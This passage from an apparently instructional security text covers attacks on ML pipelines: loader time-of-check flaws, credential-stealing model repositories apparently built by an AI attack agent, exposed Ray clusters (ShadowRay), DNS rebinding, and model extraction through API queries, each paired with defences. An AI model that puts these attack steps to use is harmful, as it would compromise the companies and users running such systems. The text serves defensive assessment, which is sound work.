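Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe flaws in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. The vulnerable versions load a model from the hub like this:

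1. The loader requests the configuration file and checks whether the repository contains custom code. If it does and the setting is off, the loader stops.
2. The loader requests the rest of the repository.
3. It reads the configuration again, from the downloaded copy, and runs any custom code it finds.

The check happens only in the first step, so an attacker can run code by making the third step find something that the first did not. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Zaban and Shani describe two versions of it, and a GitHub user named Vancir reported three more:

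- **Hidden file.** If the user named no custom code, the third step turned the missing name into the word "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`. The first step didn't look for this file, so its code ran without any change to the configuration.
- **Quick change.** An attacker who controls a repository can change its configuration between the two requests. In Zaban and Shani's tests, they had about 0.3 seconds to do it.
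- **Code from elsewhere.** In Vancir's variants, the check looked for custom code in one repository while the loader took it from another, or the user loaded a model from a local folder and the loader skipped the check.

Even a 0.3-second gap gives an attacker many chances if the repository is popular. Suppose 10,000 users a day download a model for the first time. On average, about 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 = 0.035 of them are between the two requests at any moment. An attacker who repeatedly switches the malicious configuration on and off would catch an average of one user every 29 or so attempts. Users who start a download while it is on would get the error message, which might expose the attack.

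The local-folder variants matter most for a private registry. A company that kept an internal copy of a hub model, which is good practice for other reasons, would have bypassed the check completely when it loaded the model from its own disk.

The marketplace would probably use Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, for its classifier. A flaw in the library, CVE-2026-4372 (a CVE number identifies a publicly listed vulnerability), doesn't depend on timing. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* explains that one field in the configuration file could name another repository on the hub, and the loader then downloaded and ran code from that repository even with `trust_remote_code` off. The setting covered the usual way of requesting custom code but not this field.

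Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how its researchers mapped the attack surface without a particular bug in mind. They followed untrusted data from the hub to every point where it could influence the program, and found a flaw that searching the company's code for `trust_remote_code=True` would have missed. An assessor does the same inventory work for a whole pipeline.

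The versions to look for are:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 (hidden file) | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 (quick change) | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 (code from elsewhere) | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 (configuration field) | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, or all versions before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 |

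The last row gives two ranges because the sources differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives the narrower range and adds that the attack needed an extra package, `kernels`. The narrower range is probably more exact, but updating to 5.3.0 or later fixes the problem either way.

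Diffusers 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the code is loaded. According to The Hacker News, its maintainers recommend that companies that can't update immediately load only audited repositories and search local copies for unexpected Python files.

According to longform.social, the fix for Transformers was released silently in version 5.3.0 on 3 March. INCIBE dates the public vulnerability entry to 24 May. Dependency scanners compare package versions with published vulnerabilities, so for almost 12 weeks they had no entry to match. A company that had pinned an older version, as it should, would have stayed vulnerable without a warning. The marketplace should therefore update its loaders on a schedule, perhaps monthly, as well as when a scanner raises an alarm.

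Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers. After a user approves a repository's code, the loader may fetch a newer version than the one present when loading began. It prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw. Users can avoid it by specifying a fixed revision, which is the advice given in the warning.

### The repositories that stole credentials

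On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a group of repositories that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail. The agent, ARTEX, is an attack tool that runs on a language model, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

A new account first published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a credential stealer instead of a usable model. The stealer could start in three ways, and each required something to be wrong on the victim's side:

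| Where the code was | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|
| Python files named in the configuration | Turn on `trust_remote_code` |
| Two malicious pickle files | Load them without PyTorch's weights-only setting |
| The chat template, a script that formats conversations for the model | Run the template outside a sandbox, as some servers do |

The stealer collected environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs on a cluster of machines. It uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face wouldn't stop this. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the hub but blocking uploads.

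The stealer first ran 14 seconds after the upload, when the agent tested it on its own machine. The test published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. The account then uploaded nine malformed test repositories. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights.

Hugging Face gave no warning about this second model, which contained no pickle files for a pickle scanner to detect. ThreatRoundup's contrast between the two models suggests that the first, which did contain pickles, had triggered a warning. The size check in the marketplace's admission rule would have caught the second model easily, because 7 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes.

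Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests, and two repositories meant to receive stolen data. The repositories for stolen data were empty, and JFrog found no victim apart from the agent itself. The case is therefore good evidence that the technique works, but not that it has harmed a company.

The default settings would have blocked the Python files and the pickles, but people turn these protections off. When Diffusers blocks custom code, the user sees an error message with a suggestion to inspect the code, followed by the exact argument that allows it to run. A data scientist with a deadline will probably copy the argument and skip the inspection. The marketplace should forbid that argument in build jobs and on servers. If a model needs custom code, someone other than the requester should read it, and the registry should store the reviewed copy.

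Three rules add these routes to the marketplace's attack graph:

```
runsRepoCode(J)   :- allowsRemoteCode(J).
runsRepoCode(J)   :- hasUnsafeLoader(J).
controlsJob(P, J) :- canUpload(P, M), loads(J, M),
                     runsRepoCode(J).
```

A program can determine `allowsRemoteCode` by searching the company's scripts and `hasUnsafeLoader` by comparing the lock file with the fixed versions. But before March 2026, that comparison would have counted the vulnerable versions of Transformers as safe. The isolated test load still matters because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw.

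### How to sign and verify a model

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. OpenSSF publishes a specification for signing models, in which one signature covers all the files of a model. At the marketplace, signing and verification could work like this:

1. The build service calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and any scripts.
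2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list and stores the list and signature with the model.
4. Before starting, the API server copies the folder to its own disk. It checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the build service.
5. It calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list. If a file is missing, changed or not on the list, it refuses the model.
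6. It loads the model from the copy it has just checked.

Signing the whole list prevents an intruder from combining the weights of one version with the configuration of another. The server has to refuse unlisted files because one extra file can be enough for an attack, as `None.py` showed. It also has to load the copy it checked, since reading the files from shared storage a second time would recreate the gap in Diffusers. Finally, it has to know which signer to expect, and people who can write to the registry must not be able to change that setting. Otherwise an intruder could sign a replacement with their own key and pass the check.

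A valid signature proves who signed the files, provided the signer still controls the key, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the files are harmless. The publisher of the false privacy filter could have put a valid signature on `loader.py`. Malicious software is often malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on an Ox Security study of suspicious open-source components, including servers that provide tools to AI agents. Of these servers, 82% were malicious in the first version the researchers saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

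A signature also covers only the files in the folder. If a signed configuration tells the loader to fetch code from another repository, the owner of that repository can change the code and the signature will still be valid. The attacker could likewise change the command on the text-sharing site.

Old signed versions are another weakness. Suppose the marketplace finds that its classifier learned the swindler's greeting and replaces the model with a clean one. The old model's signature is still valid, so an intruder with write access to the registry could put it back. The server's configuration should therefore specify the hash of the approved list as well as the expected signer.

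Signature checks don't yet seem to be part of the usual advice on downloaded models. HiddenLayer recommends wiping infected machines and replacing credentials, and Zaban and Shani recommend updates and fixed revisions, but neither mentions signatures. A company can't verify a publisher's signature if the publisher never made one, but the marketplace can sign each outside model itself after admitting it. That signature would show only that the registry approved these exact files, which is what the API server needs to check.

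### Which control fits which case

A fixed revision is the full identifier of one version of a repository, unlike a label such as `main`, which can later point to a different version. With a fixed revision, both requests in Diffusers would have returned the same version, so changing the repository between them would have had no effect.

Fixed revisions also protect against attacks added over several updates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two language models with a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The command that starts the program came only in an update on 26 November, so anyone who had kept to an earlier fixed revision had the program on disk but not the command. This was partly luck, because a fixed revision gives no protection if it already contains both.

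An internal mirror is a company's own store of copies from public hubs. JFrog, which sells such a store, lists access control and a record of each model's checksums among its uses. A mirror protects against new uploads only if it holds just the models someone has approved. Some mirrors fetch whatever a user requests, and these would have delivered the false privacy filter too. The company also has to block direct connections from its training jobs and API servers to the hub. That block would have prevented the Transformers library from fetching the attacker's code, despite the library's flaw.

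| Case | Best control | Why a signature alone isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| False privacy filter | Approved publishers | The impostor can sign his own files |
| Diffusers, hidden file or code from elsewhere | Patched loader | The publisher can sign a malicious file, and outside code isn't covered |
| Diffusers, quick change | Patched loader and fixed revision | The repository's owner can sign both versions |
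| Transformers, configuration field | Patched loader, and a mirror with no route to the hub | The code comes from another repository |
| Repositories found by JFrog | Approved publishers, with `trust_remote_code` off | The attacker can sign the credential stealer |
| Intruder replaces the marketplace's model in the registry | Verification at deployment | It is enough if the server checks the signer and the approved version |

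Signing alone would not have stopped the false privacy filter, because the victims chose the wrong publisher and nobody had altered that publisher's files after upload. A server configured to require OpenAI's signature would have rejected the files, but only because someone had already decided that the model must come from OpenAI. An approved-publisher list enforces the same decision without needing OpenAI to sign anything.

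Signing is most useful in the last row, because the marketplace controls both the build service that signs and the server that verifies. Signing blocks the attack path from the stolen `devCredential` to the API's answers, even if nobody has noticed the forgotten write permission. It fails if the intruder can also tamper with the build. The attacker did this at Ultralytics, where the project's own release workflow published malicious versions with valid attestations.

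The marketplace should also test the verification, since a server that logs a failed check and loads the model anyway offers no protection. On a test server, someone can, in separate tests, change one byte of the weights, add an empty Python file, sign the folder with a different key, and restore last year's model with its original signature. The server should not start in any of these cases.

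## Deployment: exposed servers and attacks through ordinary queries

The marketplace's API has to accept queries from strangers, so an attacker can reach this stage without stealing anything first. They can try to take over the server by attacking the software that runs the model. They can also send queries like any other customer and learn something about the model from the answers. A firewall can stop the first kind of attack but not the second, because the company wants its customers' queries to get through.

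### A server that runs any command it receives

Ray, the framework targeted in the ShadowRay attacks, runs Python programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Companies use it to train and serve models. Suppose the marketplace runs its classifier on a Ray cluster. An engineer starts a job by sending a web request to Ray's Jobs API, normally on port 8265 (a port is a numbered entrance to a machine, usually for one service). The request contains a command, which Ray runs.

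Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who sent a request. Oligo Security, which reported the attacks in March 2024, found that Ray's own Kubernetes guide recommended opening the dashboard on `0.0.0.0`, which means every network interface on the machine. If the cloud settings also let outside traffic reach the dashboard's port, anyone on the internet could run commands on the cluster.

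The attacker therefore didn't need a password or a clever exploit. Verifying the model's signature before loading it wouldn't have helped, because the intruder could run commands even if the model was genuine.

### The dispute over the missing login

In late 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four but refused to treat the missing authentication, CVE-2023-48022, as a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run code that people send it. The security boundary is around the whole cluster, so users have to keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale also feared that people would rely on a built-in login and neglect to secure their network.

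The first argument makes sense for a cluster on a private network, but many clusters weren't on one, and Ray's own deployment guide made that mistake easier to make. The industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the Jobs API. The second argument is weaker because it supports putting a warning next to the login rather than leaving the login out. Anyscale conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication later.

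The dispute also kept many scanners from reporting the vulnerability, because its public record was marked "disputed" and they skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list it at first. A company could therefore scan its packages, get a clean result and still have a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still has the "disputed" label, so the marketplace should set its scanners to include such entries.

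Ray got its own authentication almost two years after Anyscale's post. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced a token, a shared secret that every request must include. He wrote that it would be on unless users opted out, but in version 2.52.0 they had to turn it on. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also lists this insecure default as a vulnerability. According to Ray's documentation, tokens are on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. For versions in between, an assessor can't tell from the version number alone whether a cluster requires a token and has to check the setting.

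### What the attackers took

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The earliest sign of compromise dates from 5 September 2023, before researchers published the vulnerability. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors.

Ray's job history showed some of what the attackers did. They copied password hashes, opened connections that gave them a command line on the machines, and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs. One attacker ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in a mining pool.

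Oligo also lists what the attackers could reach:

| Found on compromised clusters | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Database credentials | Download or encrypt customer data |
| Hugging Face tokens | Replace the company's models on the hub |
| SSH keys and cloud permissions | Move to other machines |
| OpenAI and Stripe tokens | Spend the company's credit or drain its payment account |
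| A model answering live requests | Read customers' requests and change the answers |

For most of these, Oligo shows that the attackers had access but not that they used it. An assessor should still plan for all of them, because a company that finds an intruder on its server has to replace every credential the intruder could have read.

The Hugging Face tokens show how an attack on deployment can spread to the registry. The marketplace's API server only needs to read one approved model. If its credential can also write to the registry, an intruder on the server can replace the model for every other server too.

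### The billion-dollar figure

Many accounts of ShadowRay mention a billion dollars, but they differ on what the figure measures. *Towards Secure MLOps* states that attackers stole "more than $1 billion worth of data in September 2023". Oligo originally estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It did not estimate the value of stolen data, and September 2023 is only the date of the earliest trace of the attacks.

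The estimate is also rough, because Oligo doesn't explain how many machines it counted or for how long. Oligo gives $858,480 as the yearly price of an expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud (GPUs are the chips that do most of a model's calculations). At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate also doesn't represent the attackers' income, since mining usually earns far less than the hardware costs to rent.

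The marketplace should estimate its risk from its own costs rather than from the figure. It can add up the cost of renting its cluster, the cost of replacing the credentials on it, and the cost of a leak of the private messages.

### The campaign of November 2025

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a new group that exploited the same missing login. Its attack worked like this:

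1. **Finding targets.** The attackers sent Ray dashboards a job that contacted a web address they controlled. Only servers that ran the job made contact, so vulnerable servers identified themselves.
2. **Correcting mistakes.** Ray's logs showed the attackers why a command had failed, and they adjusted the next one.
3. **Spreading inside the cluster.** They used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine.
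4. **Mining.** The program aimed to use about 60% of the available processors so that nobody would notice. It also stopped rival miners.
5. **Staying.** A scheduled task downloaded the latest version of the attackers' script every 15 minutes.
6. **Spreading to other clusters.** Compromised machines searched for more open dashboards.

The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they had a new account within two hours. Reporting such accounts is worthwhile, but the victims still have to close the port.

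Mining was the most visible use of the clusters, but the attackers also took database credentials and used a tool for denial-of-service attacks. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the scripts because they contained long explanatory comments. This is plausible but makes little difference to the defence, because a server that runs any command will run a script whether a person or a model wrote it.

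More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

On one cluster in the campaign, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden miner was apparently occupying 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The marketplace should therefore take readings from the machines or the cloud provider as well as from Ray.

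### The same mistake in several inference servers

An inference server is a program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Large models often need several processes that send each other messages. In 2025, Oligo's researchers found that servers from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, received some of these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unsafely unpacked them with pickle.

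A pickle message can run code, just as a pickle model file can. An attacker who can reach the connection can send a message that runs a command as soon as the server unpacks it. The Hacker News (2025) traces the problem to Meta's Llama framework and the vulnerability CVE-2024-50050. Developers had copied the unsafe code between projects, sometimes line for line according to Oligo Security.

The marketplace's rule that the API server may load only safetensors files covers the model but not the messages between the server's own processes. To find out whether the deployment stage still uses pickle, an assessor has to search the server software as well as the model folder.

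Copied code is also hard for dependency scanners to catch. If one project fixes its version, the copies in other projects stay vulnerable, and a scanner won't flag them unless each has its own vulnerability entry. Searching the source code for the unsafe pattern works better because it doesn't depend on the project's name.

### The attacks of 2026

In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another Ray vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it, one of the tightest deadlines it issues, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

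This attack reaches a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop, even if that copy accepts connections only from the laptop itself. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how:

1. The developer opens a malicious web page or sees a malicious advertisement while Ray is running.
2. The attacker makes the page's web address point to the laptop, a trick called DNS rebinding. The browser now treats Ray as part of the attacker's website, so it lets the page send requests to it.
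3. Ray tries to reject requests from browsers by checking whether a field called `User-Agent` starts with "Mozilla". In Firefox and Safari, the page can change this field.
4. Ray accepts the request and runs the attacker's command.

Chrome doesn't let a page change the field, so the attack didn't work there. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the check in November 2025, almost nine months before CISA's warning. Saglam advises users to look for old versions in lock files, base images and long-lived notebook environments.

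Earlier that month, CISA had listed a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building applications with language models. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker without a login could combine several API functions to run code on versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. CISA's listings show that somebody has exploited these vulnerabilities, but not how many companies were affected.

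### Isolation, authentication and patching

No single control covers all four cases:

| Weakness | Network isolation | Authentication | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray without a login (ShadowRay) | Keeps outsiders away | Rejects jobs without the token | Adds the token, which users of earlier versions than 2.61 may have to turn on |
| Ray reached through a browser | Doesn't help, because the browser is already inside | Works, because the page can't read the token | Fixes it from 2.52.0 |
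| Pickle messages in inference servers | Keeps outsiders away | Works only if the check comes before unpacking | Each project has to fix its own copy |
| Langflow | Keeps outsiders away | A login in front of Langflow would help | Requires a version later than 1.10.0 |

The marketplace should start with network isolation, because only its API needs to be public. Ray's dashboard and the connections between the server's processes can stay on a private network. Engineers then need a VPN or encrypted tunnel to reach the dashboard, which is a small daily inconvenience.

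Isolation is less protective once an intruder is inside. Saglam warns that every machine within the boundary is effectively allowed to submit work to the cluster. Two rules add this to the marketplace's attack graph, with I as a second job or server:

```
controlsJob(P, J) :- canReach(P, J), acceptsCommands(J),
                     noLogin(J).
canReach(P, J)    :- controlsJob(P, I), sameNetwork(I, J).
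```

Under the second rule, an attacker can move from one compromised job to the next. If the marketplace's import job shares a network with Ray, a hostile dataset file could give an attacker control of the API server even if no port is open to the internet. Requiring a token removes the `noLogin` condition, and putting the import job on a separate network removes the `sameNetwork` condition.

Tokens take effort to set up because every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same one. This includes the software that collects performance figures, unless the company exempts it. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, a machine without the token fails to connect, so a company that upgrades before distributing the token will interrupt its service.

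The token is also a single secret that everyone shares, so it can't be used to identify which engineer started a job or limit what that engineer may do. By default Ray stores it as plain text, and it doesn't expire. Ray's security guide describes the token as an addition to network isolation and says that Ray doesn't isolate the jobs in a cluster from each other. The marketplace should therefore give its API server a cluster of its own, although this leaves some computing power unused because the two workloads can no longer share idle machines.

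A token would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers, who sent commands without any credential. It is less certain to stop someone who has already stolen credentials, because an intruder who can read a developer's files can probably read the token as well.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can attack the marketplace's model without touching the server software. In model extraction, the attacker sends many permitted queries and trains a copy on the answers. Foundjem and colleagues describe the process as repeated: the attacker queries the model, uses the answers to improve a substitute, and queries again. For the marketplace it could go like this:

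1. A partner site collects 200,000 messages from its own users.
2. It sends them to the API and saves the answers, "scam" or "harmless" with a score.
3. It downloads the same public classifier that the marketplace started with and fine-tunes it on these answers.
4. It compares the copy with the API on new messages and sends more of the kind on which they disagree.

The third step is easier than it would be for a model built from scratch. Most of the marketplace's model is already public, so the partner only needs to reproduce the effect of the fine-tuning.

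Copying a model through its API could also be cheap. Suppose contractors charge 5 cents to label a message and the API charges a tenth of a cent per answer. Then 200,000 labels would cost $10,000 from the contractors and $200 from the API. A company that sells answers for much less than it paid for its labels gives customers a reason to copy the model.

A scammer can also use a copy of the model to test thousands of wordings and send only those that pass. Some will fail against the real model, but the marketplace won't see the practice attempts.

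Other attacks also use ordinary queries but have different aims:

- **Membership inference** needs a particular record and the model's answers about it, and reveals whether that record was in the training data.
- **Adversarial inputs** need only the ability to change one's own input, usually with some feedback, and gain a wrong answer for that input.
- **Prompt injection** needs a way to put text in front of a language model that follows instructions, and gains influence over what the model writes or does.

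The marketplace's classifier only sorts messages, so prompt injection doesn't apply to it. It would apply if the company replaced the classifier with a general language model prompted to judge whether a message is a scam.

Foundjem and colleagues count model stealing from commercial language-model APIs among the threats missing from ATLAS. The best-known accusation is that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its V3 model through repeated unauthorized queries to OpenAI's models. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports this allegation, citing a 2025 article by Matthew Gault. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim because the provider has the query logs and the accused company has the training data. The allegation shows that companies take extraction seriously, but it is poor evidence for how many queries an attack needs or which control would stop it.

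### How much the score gives away

The marketplace could make copying harder by returning less detail. A simpler model shows why the score is valuable. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 words a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, together with a constant b. It turns the sum z into a score p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who sees an exact score p can undo this calculation with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). For an empty message, z equals b. For a message with only the word "prize", z equals b plus the weight of "prize", so subtracting b gives the weight. Repeating this for every word gives the attacker the whole model after 10,001 queries.

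If the API returns only "scam" or "harmless", each answer contains at most one bit of information. To learn 10,001 unknown numbers to a precision of 10 bits each (about three decimal digits), the attacker needs at least 100,010 answers. If the API instead returns a score rounded to a whole percentage, each of the 101 possible answers contains at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits on average, so the minimum falls to about 15,000. Compared with returning exact scores, rounding therefore raises the minimum number of queries by only about 50%, while removing the score raises it tenfold.

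The marketplace's real classifier is far more complicated, and nobody could recover its parameters this way. But an attacker only needs a model that gives the same answers on most messages. Labels alone are enough to train one, since the marketplace trained its own classifier on labels it bought from contractors. Hiding the score should slow copying but can't prevent it.

Hiding the score also makes the service less useful to honest partners. One site may want to block a message only when the model is very certain, while another may want to review every doubtful case, and both need the score to do so. The marketplace could return one of three answers (block, review or pass), which would serve many partners and reveal less than a percentage.

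### Limits and query patterns

A query limit works much better against sellers than against partners. Suppose a seller may send 200 messages a day and learns only whether each one got through. Collecting 200,000 answers would take one account 1,000 days, or 100 accounts ten days. The limit is useful only if opening 100 accounts is difficult, so it should be combined with checks on new accounts.

A partner site that normally sends 40,000 messages a day would collect 200,000 answers in five days of ordinary business. Any limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent the partner from using the service it pays for. A contract that forbids training on the answers may deter an honest company, but the marketplace would struggle to prove a violation.

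A separate limit on blocked messages is a better defence against swindlers who try one wording after another. The company could suspend an account after five blocked messages in a day. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, an honest seller who sends 100 messages in a day has about a 0.34% chance of being suspended. With 1,000 such sellers, the company would wrongly suspend an average of three or four a day. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a seller whose usual wording resembles a scam will be blocked repeatedly. A delay or a quick human review would be fairer than suspension.

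Query-pattern detection flags customers who use the API unusually. The marketplace could look for long series of messages that differ by one word, one-word messages like those in the example above, or groups of new accounts that send similar texts. These checks would catch a careless attacker but not the partner who saves the answers to its users' real messages, because its queries are the same as before.

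Detection also requires the marketplace to keep queries for a while. These are private messages, some from other companies' customers, so the log becomes another target for thieves. The marketplace could keep counts and hashes for most messages and the full text only for suspicious accounts, though hashes can't show that two messages are similar unless they are identical.

None of these controls reliably stops an adversarial message that works the first time. Adversarial training may help, but in the pedestrian detector it also worsened results on ordinary images.

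### What a port scan can find

An external port scan tries to connect to a company's machines from the internet and lists the ports that accept connections. It is a good test for ShadowRay because the weakness is an open Ray dashboard. The scan would have found that dashboard even while vulnerability scanners did not flag the disputed CVE entry.

After Oligo's first report, Anyscale released a tool that has an outside server try to connect to the ports Ray is using. The tool can miss an open port if the firewall forwards traffic from a different port number. It can also raise a false alarm, because it doesn't check whether Ray is the program behind the port or whether that program requires a login. The marketplace can check whether its own cluster will run anyone's job by sending it a harmless one from outside, without a token.

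The scan doesn't help detect exposure to the browser attack, because a laptop that accepts only local connections has no port open to the outside. An assessor can check the version instead, since every version of Ray before 2.52.0 has the vulnerability. Even a single piece of software can therefore require both methods.

A port scan can't assess extraction. It would show that the marketplace's API is open and encrypted, as it should be. The result would be the same whether the API returns exact scores or only labels, and whether or not a partner has already copied the model.

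To measure that risk, the company has to attack its own model. It could send 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 messages to the API, fine-tune the public classifier on each set of answers, and see how often each resulting copy agrees with the real model on new messages. It should also test the public classifier fine-tuned on a few thousand independently labelled messages, because a copy is only worth stealing if it does better than that. Repeating the test without scores would show whether hiding them slows copying enough to justify the inconvenience to partners.

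## Choosing controls for each stage under a budget

The marketplace now has more useful controls on its list than a small team can introduce in one year. Pinning packages, shortening the life of credentials, building a test machine for models and distributing tokens to servers all take up the same engineers' time. A published ranking can help the company decide what to do first, but the company has to add its own costs and attack paths.

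### How RAND ranks controls

RAND's lists of controls belong to a guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, which comes with a tool that recommends controls based on a user's answers. For each control, the guide names the threats it addresses. These come from OWASP's lists and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which classifies attacks on models. RAND then adds up the weights of those threats:

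priority of control c = Σ w_t · m_ct

Here w_t is the weight of threat t, and m_ct is 1 if control c addresses threat t and 0 if it doesn't. If model theft had a weight of 3 and denial of service a weight of 2, a control that addresses both would score 5.

The table shows the top two controls from each of RAND's lists. The deploy phase covers stored model weights, so it corresponds mostly to the registry here, and the operate phase corresponds to deployment.

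| Phase and list | Top control | Next control |
|---|---|---|
| Design: algorithms | Penetration tests and simulated break-ins | Encryption and access control for data |
| Design: staff | Access to sensitive data by clearance level | Access rules and security training for each role |
| Design: own hardware | Firewall that checks requests and responses | Limits on who may enter sensitive areas |
| Design: cloud | Confidential computing, which protects data during processing | Secure storage with controlled access |
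| Design: data | Monitoring for unauthorized access | Encryption and access control for stored data |
| Develop: training | Anonymization and use of less personal data | Isolated training environments |
| Develop: evaluation | Simulated attacks | Penetration tests and fuzzing (sending malformed inputs) |
| Deploy: model weights | Access by role | Encryption |
| Operate: internal use | Monitoring of how people use the model | Input validation |
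| Operate: external products | Input validation | Monitoring of how people use the model |

RAND also groups its controls into 15 families, and 11 of these appear in all four phases. The exceptions are output monitoring, secure deployment processes, runtime monitoring and decommissioning. Stages therefore differ more in how engineers apply the families than in which ones they need. For the marketplace, access control means letting contractors change labels but not messages, giving each training job a narrow credential, restricting write access to the registry's storage, and requiring a token on the Ray cluster. Each of these tasks has its own cost and needs a separate line in the budget.

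The weighted sum favours controls that are relevant to many threats, whether or not they work well against any of them. In RAND's *Operate*, the full list for that phase, monitoring of internal use has 19 threats beside it, while a limit on requests has three. But monitoring often detects an attack only after it has begun, and the formula has no term for that difference or for cost. (None of the three threats beside the request limit is model theft, although a limit does slow down copying.)

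Some of the links between controls and threats are also weak, and a formula that counts links can't correct for those that shouldn't be there. RAND says anonymization reduces data poisoning, but removing names and phone numbers from the marketplace's messages would not remove the swindler's odd greeting. RAND's *Deploy*, the full list for stored weights, includes backups as a control against model theft, although each backup is another copy a thief could steal.

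The same list includes hash and digital signature checks, but the shorter ranked list omits them. All six ranked controls restrict, isolate or encrypt the weights. That ranking makes sense for a company whose model cost millions to train. The marketplace fine-tuned a public classifier, so an attacker replacing the model is a greater threat than one reading it.

RAND's order is hard to check because the lists show threats without their weights. For example, the lists show the same threats for storing model weights on secure servers and for isolating that storage, but only secure servers are on the ranked list. There may have been no room for both. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) rates the difficulty and consequences of attacks as low, moderate or high, with some ratings in between. If the threat weights come from these ratings, someone had to decide how many times worse "high" is than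 "moderate".

### Official control lists

A company that works for a government may have to start from an official list of security controls. The main US list is SP 800-53, which covers federal systems. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST is organising these overlays by use case, unlike RAND's lists, which are organised by phase.

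One use case, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, fits the marketplace closely, but NIST (2026) has released this overlay only as a discussion draft and is still asking readers which controls to add. NIST intends to put the content into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), last updated in January 2026, lists only one publication, a taxonomy of attacks. The marketplace can use the draft to look for controls it has forgotten, but it shouldn't tell a customer that it complies with a finished standard.

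Two other official guides help assign the work. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* connects ATLAS to controls based on NIST's standards, which suits an analyst who has already described threats in ATLAS terms. The US Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* has separate tables of priorities for security staff and for data scientists and engineers. The marketplace could copy that division, because a security officer can't convert a training script to safetensors and a data scientist usually can't change the firewall.

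### Twelve weeks of work

Suppose the marketplace has 12 weeks of an engineer's time. The analyst rates the likelihood and damage of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. The numbers here are invented, and a real list of threats would be longer and would include poisoned messages.

| Threat | Likelihood | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad package | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Stolen credential | 3 | 5 | 15 |
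| Model file that runs code | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Swapped model | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Open server | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Extraction | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The scores add up to 75. The analyst then estimates how many weeks each control would take and how much of a threat's score it would remove.

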